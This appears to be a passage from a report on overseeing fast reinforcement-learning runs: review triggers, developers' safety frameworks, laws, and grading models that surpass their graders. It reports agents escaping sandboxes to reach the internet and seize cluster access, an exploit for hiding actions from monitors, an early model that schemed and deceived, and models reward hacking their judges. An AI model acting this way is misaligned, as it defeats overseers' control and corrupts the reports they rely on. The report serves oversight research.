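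The invented run could combine these methods. Suppose automatic tests run every hour and people start a two-day review when the score reaches 30%, on day 1.1. They finish on day 3.1, when the model scores 49%. Their findings describe the 30% checkpoint, so the developer then pauses the run for a shorter review of what has changed since. The early review gives people time to prepare their tests and safeguards, which makes the pause shorter.

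### Triggers by time, computation and score

Reviews at fixed times are the easiest to plan around. Daily reviews of the invented run would total ten, slightly fewer than under the interval rule, but the score would rise by more than 5 points on each of the first four days. If the developer doubled the number of chips, the model would gain 19 points before the first review instead of 9.

Scheduling reviews by computation solves the problem of extra chips. The eleven reviews would still happen at the same accelerator-hour counts, though the shortest gap would shrink from six hours to three. This trigger fails when the same amount of computation starts to produce larger gains. In Khatri and colleagues' study, a larger model outperformed a smaller one while using a sixth of the RL computation, so a schedule copied from the smaller model would have placed reviews much too far apart. Restarts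 like Microsoft's also cause trouble, because the new run begins with much of the skill gained in the old one.

A review trigger based on test scores adjusts to faster chips and better training recipes, but only for abilities the test covers. It can also miss a model that deliberately does badly, or one that suddenly improves past the threshold between tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's plan to test when it sees a meaningful gain, because by then the gain may already be too large for the safeguards. The paper recommends frequent, regular tests.

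The triggers fail in different ways, so reviewers should use them all together. In the invented run, they could look again after 25% more computation, a 5-point gain or 48 hours, whichever comes first, and after any restart or change of recipe. The 48-hour limit would matter only if the run slowed down or stalled.

### What people still have to decide

Software can check whether a score has reached 50%, but people have to decide why 50% matters and what should happen when the model reaches it. They should write this down before the run, when there is less pressure to move the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers record their methods and scoring criteria in advance for a similar reason. It adds that settling every detail in advance can be a mistake, because testers often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it.

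People also have to interpret results that don't make sense. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the measurement depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated certain results. An automatic trigger based on that measurement would have depended on the same judgement. People also need to check unexpectedly low scores, which may come from a broken test or deliberate underperformance.

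The decision to resume needs a named person with the authority to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers separating the people who run tests from those who decide how to act on the results, so that project deadlines put less pressure on the testers. During OpenAI's September incident, the failed shutdown left staff unsure whether the run should have stopped. OpenAI later decided not to resume training that model and planned a new run with changes to the alignment training. It now also wants structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

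## What developers and governments require while a model is training

Models in training are already subject to developers' own rules and to laws in Europe and the United States. Most of these rules require tests before a model is released, but few specify how often anyone must examine it during training. A developer could follow most of them and still have no human review the model until the end of the hypothetical ten-day run.

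### OpenAI's thresholds and the Astra case

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, while a model at the Critical threshold would create a new kind of risk.

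The framework requires tests before OpenAI releases a frontier model. It also covers agents that are a substantial advance, even if only staff will use them. OpenAI tests a checkpoint during training only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

OpenAI first runs automatic tests, with warning levels it sets in advance. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for deeper tests, such as trials by human experts. The group then recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

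If a model reaches the High capability level, OpenAI must have suitable security during development and add safeguards before release. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

These rules would catch a fast rise only if OpenAI expected one. If it based its forecast for the invented run on an older, slower run, it might see no reason to test a checkpoint partway through, and the first required tests would come after day 10.

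One of the thresholds concerns speed. A model is Critical for self-improvement if it produces a new generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, and keeps up that pace for several months. Nobody could confirm this during a ten-day run. The framework also counts a model as Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, which a test of a single checkpoint could reveal.

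OpenAI determined on 7 August that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September, 25 days later, which was enough time for the invented run to finish twice.

OpenAI took precautions before it had confirmed the finding. It began monitoring all use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security requirements to Astra's training. On 18 August, many Astra jobs were still on hold, but some training continued where the new security was in place. This may be consistent with the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards and lets OpenAI decide what counts as suitable.

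For a run that lasts days, this rule could work only if the developer acts on a provisional finding. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the law, describes the same approach. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic has moved away from fixed triggers. The first version of its policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. From October 2024, the policy required a full assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up.

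The fourfold rule suited pretraining better than RL. A developer would have needed 80 RL runs the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's to reach a fourfold increase in raw computation, although a single run took that model well past the average AIME contestant. Anthropic tied its rule to automated tests in risky areas, so a large gain on those tests could have met the threshold, but only if someone ran them during training.

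On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) released a rewritten policy that dropped its unconditional promise to pause and introduced Risk Reports, which the company said it would publish every three to six months. A developer could complete 9 to 18 ten-day training runs between reports.

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and includes procedures for outside review of these reports. Anthropic says that since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request such a review and has had to approve the reviewers. Outside review makes a report more trustworthy without making it available any sooner.

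Anthropic's 24-hour restriction on Claude Mythos Preview, described earlier, is better suited to fast runs. The tests began once a usable version existed, so they would have come before wider internal use no matter how quickly the model had improved.

In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 version replaced these figures with alert thresholds, set low enough to warn that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next tests. Like the safety margin in the previous section, these thresholds work only if the developer knows when the next tests will be and how fast the score is rising. The September 2025 version added a safety review before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

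Meta's February 2025 framework is stricter about what happens when a model reaches a risk threshold than about when the model is tested. Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached the critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk, and to withhold release of a model that reached the high threshold. Senior decision-makers review the assessments. But the promise to stop offers little protection if nobody tests the model until several days after it crosses the threshold.

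### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI added much faster controls after two incidents in 2026. In July, agents using an internal research model broke out of an environment that should have kept them off the internet. They ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Diario TI reports that the agents were taking a cybersecurity test at the time, and that OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on those tests.

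On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold, and it was running smaller ones to gather evidence about the models' behaviour. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the July incident and early evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities, so a capability finding had helped to slow training before release, as the frameworks intend.

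The second pause followed the incident on 20 September, when a research model gained limited internet access during training. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI stopped all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The training reward had correctly penalised the behaviour but had not prevented it.

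OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its research environments, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before resuming.

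An 11-day pause would more than double the length of the invented run. If the developer had no other work for its chips, the idle time would cost about $264,000, more than the run itself. Developers therefore have a strong financial reason to find such weaknesses before a run begins.

### Safety cases, stage reviews and faster monitoring

On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines for making a safety case for a training run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they cover only RL training. Under the guidelines, developers should have both people and AI agents check the training data, keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and set limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested. If a monitor finds a serious problem, it should alert someone on call and automatically pause the run.

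The guidelines also say that developers should have checkpoints from frontier runs attack the company's own sandboxes and networks, after analysing whether this is safe. This tests the security against a model about as capable as the one it has to contain. If the model is improving quickly, the developer would need to repeat the test with newer checkpoints, because a sandbox that contained the model on day 2 might not contain it on day 8.

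OpenAI requires a link to an approved safety case to start any research job that uses a model as an agent (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). When a job starts, it gets an identification number from Control Room, the system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks all the jobs that depend on it, so a fault can't leave them running without a way to stop them.

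OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and external release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may take part in these decisions, with oversight from the board committee. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. It says it has held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

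These reviews are OpenAI's best protection against a rapid rise in capability, because they don't depend on anyone predicting it. Whether the invented run took ten days or ten hours, staff would have to wait for a review before using the model. The reviews don't prevent harm during training, though, and the September model reached the internet while it was still in the research stage.

During training, OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring and on cutting models off from the internet. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October, says the company now monitors every RL run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how this works in a frontier run. A second AI model reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free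 up space. If the second model sees something suspicious, an investigating agent examines the history of the case and can run code to check the evidence.

A single turn can last a long time, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Even on the first day of the invented run, the score would rise by only about 0.2 points between checks.

OpenAI also replayed the July incident with the new monitors switched on. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the replay itself and already knew what kind of behaviour the monitors had to find. The September incident is better evidence because the monitors caught it quickly in a live run.

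Outside testers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the testers it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

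A perfect misalignment monitor could still miss a rise in capability. In the invented run, the model could go from 48% on day 3 to 68% on day 8.4 without doing anything wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a similar limit. The company tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour from step to step during RL, and uses this to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. To detect the crossing on day 3.3, OpenAI would also need to track capability scores and decide beforehand which score should pause the run.

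### Which checkpoints people have tested

Findings from an early checkpoint can still change the model. In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even internally. In the system card, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic attributes the results largely to that version's readiness to follow harmful instructions, which it reduced in later training before release.

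Tests shortly before launch, like Apollo's of Meta's Muse Spark, leave less room for changes.

| Model | Version examined | Examined by | Time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Early version | Apollo Research | – | Anthropic reduced the main problem in later training |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First usable version | Anthropic | 24 hours | Anthropic allowed it into internal tools |
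| Muse Spark | Shortly before launch | Apollo Research | – | Meta investigated, then released it |
| OpenAI's September research model | Still in training | OpenAI's monitors, then staff | 15 minutes to the alert | OpenAI stopped the run and abandoned the model |

Like Anthropic with Mythos Preview, OpenAI found problems with a model designed to work alone for very long periods only after internal use had begun. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, by thezvi, quotes the company's statement that limited internal use revealed unwanted behaviour its deployment evaluations had not captured. Passing a short test before internal use is therefore a reason to widen employees' access gradually, with monitoring, rather than all at once.

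Testers can also disagree about whether a model has improved. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reviews OpenAI's system card for its November 2026 models. He reads OpenAI's own biology tests as showing very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but the outside group Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found both gains and losses. On cyber tests, the UK's AI Security Institute placed GPT-6.2 Astra among the leading models, while the testing company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

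If testers disagree this much about two finished models, a small difference between checkpoints a few days apart is even harder to interpret. Reviewers should use the same tests and settings at each checkpoint, and be wary of comparing one group's result on day 2 with another group's on day 8.

Tests showed that the GPT-6.2 models had become easier to trick into helping with dangerous requests, so OpenAI adjusted what they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that met the High threshold for self-improvement. Readers could better judge how quickly such an ability appeared if system cards listed the date and training step of each checkpoint tested.

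### Laws and voluntary commitments

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring tests during a run. Companies that sign it agree to carry out lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, training computation or stage of development, among other things. A company could therefore comply by adopting the interval rule from the previous section, but the code lets each company choose its own interval.

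OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for risk assessment during development but requires its main set of tests only before deployment. Its examples of triggers for lighter tests are the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. Neither would require a test partway through the hypothetical training run unless someone had already noticed the rise in capability.

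OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update its safety report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if their capabilities haven't materially changed or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This schedule is sensible for released models but far too slow for a model in training.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This extends oversight to models the public can't use. With three months between summaries, a developer could finish nine runs like this report's hypothetical one before the next summary was due.

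CPO Magazine reports that New York and Illinois have also passed laws requiring developers to have risk frameworks. The Illinois law gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety failure and requires a yearly outside audit of their security safeguards. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets the same 72-hour limit for reporting safety incidents. The invented model improves from 20% to 48% in that time. More importantly, a rapid rise in test scores isn't itself an incident, so a developer may have nothing to report.

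Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported on 3 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The auditor deadline would not by itself detect a fast rise in capability, because it sets no schedule for examining models. But auditors with access to training records could check whether a company's own rules work.

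OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work from a secure space on site to assess the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. These assessors could choose a recent run at random, plot its test scores by the hour and mark each time a person examined the model. The largest rise between consecutive marks would show how far the company had let the model improve without human review.

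## Judging outputs once the model is better than its graders

Besides reviewing a training run, people supply much of what the model learns from. Contractors and experts write tasks and reference answers, grade work that no program can check, and choose the better of two responses to train reward models. Most of this happens before the run, when the people are still better than the model. If the model becomes better than them partway through, training still rewards answers that match their judgments, including the mistaken ones.

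Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so people can remain useful graders for some time after the model becomes better than they are at the task. The contractors in the invented run solve 50% of the problems, but they may judge far more than 50% of the model's answers correctly.

### Graders who are right 90% of the time

Suppose the graders judge 90% of answers correctly, however good the model is. When the model gets half of 1,000 answers right, they reject 450 of the 500 wrong answers and 50 of the 500 right ones, so 10% of the rejected answers are right. Once the model gets 95% right, they reject 45 of the 50 wrong answers and 95 of the 950 right ones, so about 68% of the rejected answers are right.

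| Model's accuracy | Answers approved | Rejected answers that are right | Approved answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 3% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 70% | 66% | 21% | 5% |
| 90% | 82% | 50% | 1% |
| 95% | 86% | 68% | 0.6% |

If the graders are right with probability a and the model with probability p, the share of rejected answers that are right is

(1 − a)p / ((1 − a)p + a(1 − p))

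Half of all rejections are mistaken when p equals a, and more than half are mistaken once the model is right more often than its graders. The invented run ends at 70% and never reaches that point with these graders. If they judged only 60% of answers correctly, it would reach that point on day 5.2.

Training can still work when graders err 10% of the time, because they approve 90% of right answers and only 10% of wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of scoring errors in RL. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on a random 40% of questions, and the model's score on a maths test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under clean scoring. A different model collapsed when they reversed 30%.

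Random errors waste more of the training as the model improves. When all 16 attempts at a problem are correct, the model learns nothing from a perfect grader's scores. Graders who are right 90% of the time would reject at least one attempt in 81% of such groups, and training would then push the model away from a correct answer.

Mistakes that graders share are more dangerous because they allow reward hacking. In another experiment in the survey, the scorer wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The trained model had a final pass rate of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under clean scoring. Human graders who all trust confident prose would make this kind of error, and a reward model trained on their choices would repeat it in every batch.

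The constant 90% is also optimistic, because a better model's remaining mistakes tend to be harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite an AI grader that, without an answer key, caught 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. If human graders also caught only 17% of wrong answers but still approved 90% of right ones, their approval of an answer from a model that is right 95% of the time would barely lower the chance that the answer is wrong, from 5% to 4.6%.

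### Signs that the model has passed its graders

The clearest sign that a model has become better than its graders is that experts who look into a disagreement keep deciding in the model's favour. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When the experts looked more closely, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra was right in every one of those cases.

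Graders can be less capable than one model but still much more capable than another. On the same problems, weaker models made mistakes an expert would easily notice, such as using five-dimensional formulas in a four-dimensional problem.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger audit. Specialists examined 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol on six physics tests. They traced 194 to flawed questions or reference answers, 95 to graders that marked a right answer wrong, and only 19 (6%) to the model. On four of the tests they looked only at questions where every attempt had failed, which made faulty questions more likely to turn up.

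Falling agreement among graders is another warning sign. Two graders who are each right 90% of the time and err independently agree on 82% of answers. If their accuracy drops to 70%, they agree on only 58%. High agreement is less informative because graders can make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading AI judges were together worth only about two independent votes.

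Reviewers should also compare the graders' approval with a check that isn't part of the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on maths problems with a weaker model as the judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that and quickly passed it. The judge's approval then kept rising while the share of right answers fell. The researchers could see this only because they had kept an answer key out of the training. Among other tricks, the model had learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, so it may be worth tracking whether graders put less effort into each answer.

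### Stronger experts and checkable answers

Hiring better graders helps up to a point. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each candidate problem for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems, and many of the tests rejected working code.

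That comes to about 82 of the 500 problems. If all 82 were impossible to pass, an otherwise perfect model would score no more than about 84%, and reviewers might mistake this for the limit of the model's ability. Improvement in the best scores had slowed sharply, with a rise from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

Developers can also rely less on graders by setting tasks that a program can check. Chandra and colleagues did this for problems whose answer was a formula. They gave the agents a value for each quantity in the formula, so the answer became a number too specific to guess.

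People still have to write the answer key, and the checking program can be too strict. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that such programs had rejected, which found that 38.5% were correct. The programs had rejected most of these because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Developers can fix these errors fairly easily, but only if someone reads a sample of the rejected answers.

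### AI-written critiques and other help for graders

A grader who would miss a mistake working alone may recognise it when an AI model points it out. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, the worst 30, and all of them together 93. The seven that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the results don't show how much time graders would lose checking them.

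Scientists have found such reviews useful on real papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Some credited the AI with major points that the human reviewers had missed. One thought the AI reviews were very good on technical matters but said the human reviews made points that "can only come from years of experience".

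A critique helps only if the critic is better at judging answers than the grader and the grader checks the critique's claims. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using five pairs of AI models on coding and logic problems. In three pairs, the critique cut the share of wrong answers that the grader accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the grader, and the grader tended to summarise the critique instead of checking it. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

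In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI fact-checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time and the AI 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of the human graders was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the people could also see the AI's search results and selected quotations, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

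Graders who saw more of the AI's work, including its reasoning and verdict, tended to follow it even where it was wrong. The quotations improved graders' accuracy at first, but not in a later round, when the graders had more practice and were right 82.7% of the time without help. A developer who tests a form of assistance before a run should therefore test it again during the run, because both the graders and the model will have changed.

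### Debate between models

In a debate, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. The hope is that a judge who could not find one model's mistake alone will recognise it when the other model points it out.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people, using ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants began with a false belief. Participants chose between two statements before and after reading a debate. A comparison group instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for its assigned side. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) made a similar comparison using claims about COVID-19. In both studies, debate helped people more than a single adviser did.

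| Help given to people | Source | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations, on the AI's least certain cases | Jain and colleagues | 69.3% | 73.3% |
| Debate | Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a weighted vote among several judges | Carro and colleagues | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| One adviser | Carro and colleagues | 51.3% | 48.8% |
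| One adviser who disagrees with the judge | *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 62.8% | 58.7% |

Debate gave the largest gains, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from chance. A one-round debate did not help in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study. At present, debate seems to work better for correcting people's prior beliefs than for making them reliable graders.

Results are mixed when AI models do the judging. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised one model's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while another's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but made stronger judges about 3% worse.

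Kenton and colleagues used debate during training. They rewarded a critic for persuading the judge that the answer was wrong, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling, which matters most when people have no answer key to help them decide when to stop training.

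The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, until the researchers limited them to 150 words. So far the method has worked on maths problems with an AI judge, a setting quite different from human graders assessing open-ended work.

### Auditing a small sample in depth

Developers can't have experts spend a day on every answer, but they can have them re-examine 20 randomly chosen answers that the graders rejected. If the model is right 50% of the time, as in the row of the earlier table where graders are still ahead of it, the experts should overturn about 2 of those rejections. If the model is right 95% of the time, they should overturn about 14. Ten experts, each spending a day per answer, could tell these cases apart in two days.

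Approved answers need a larger sample because fewer of them are wrong. With the same model, at 95% accuracy, about 2 of 300 approved answers would be wrong if the graders were still right 90% of the time, and about 14 if they caught only 17% of mistakes. An audit limited to rejections could easily mislead, because the share it overturned would rise from 68% to about 92% either if the graders had declined in this way or if they were as good as ever and the model had improved to 99% accuracy.

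Auditors have to work out their own answers before they see the model's, or they may find its argument persuasive. But they don't all need to be better physicists or programmers than the model. Ansari and colleagues describe a problem on which the model found the three correct numbers in all four attempts, then added up their reciprocals when the task was to add up the numbers themselves. A careful reader could catch that mistake without being able to do the physics.

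### Labels that describe an earlier model

Elasky and colleagues note that developers usually collect human labels separately from training, which causes delays and lets the labels fall out of step with the model's current outputs. Suppose the developer of the invented run spends two weeks before training collecting verdicts on the starting model's answers. About 80% of those answers are wrong, many of them probably in obvious ways. By day 7 the model scores 65%, and the old verdicts used to train the reward model include few examples of the subtler mistakes that remain.

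The old verdicts are still true of the old answers, so developers can keep them, but they also need verdicts on new answers. At five minutes each, 500 verdicts would take five people about a day. The model gains 10 points in that time if they start on day 1, but only 2 if they start on day 7. Verdicts therefore go out of date fastest early in the run. Later verdicts stay current for longer, but the graders are less likely to be right.

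### What people want

Some judgements stay with people however capable the model becomes, because they depend on what people want. Jain and colleagues point out that people are by definition more accurate than any AI about human preferences. A model may be better than its users at checking whether a proof is valid, but they remain the authority on whether they wanted a short answer, how much risk they will accept to save time, and which requests an assistant should refuse.

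Many grading tasks mix questions of fact with questions of preference. Someone comparing two bridge designs has to consider whether each would stand and how much extra safety is worth paying for. A model may judge the first question better, but the second is up to the people who will pay for the bridge and use it. Developers should ask graders these questions separately. A grader who prefers a report because of an invented statistic has made a factual mistake, but a reward model will learn it as a preference for invented statistics.

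Choosing what to work on is partly a matter of preference too. Chandra and colleagues found that agents asked to propose physics problems focused on details that a person might find uninteresting, and concluded that people still need to set the direction. They base this on experience and conversations, not measurements. Part of a physicist's taste is a prediction about which problems will be fruitful, and models may come to make that prediction better than people do, but people still have to decide what they most want to understand.
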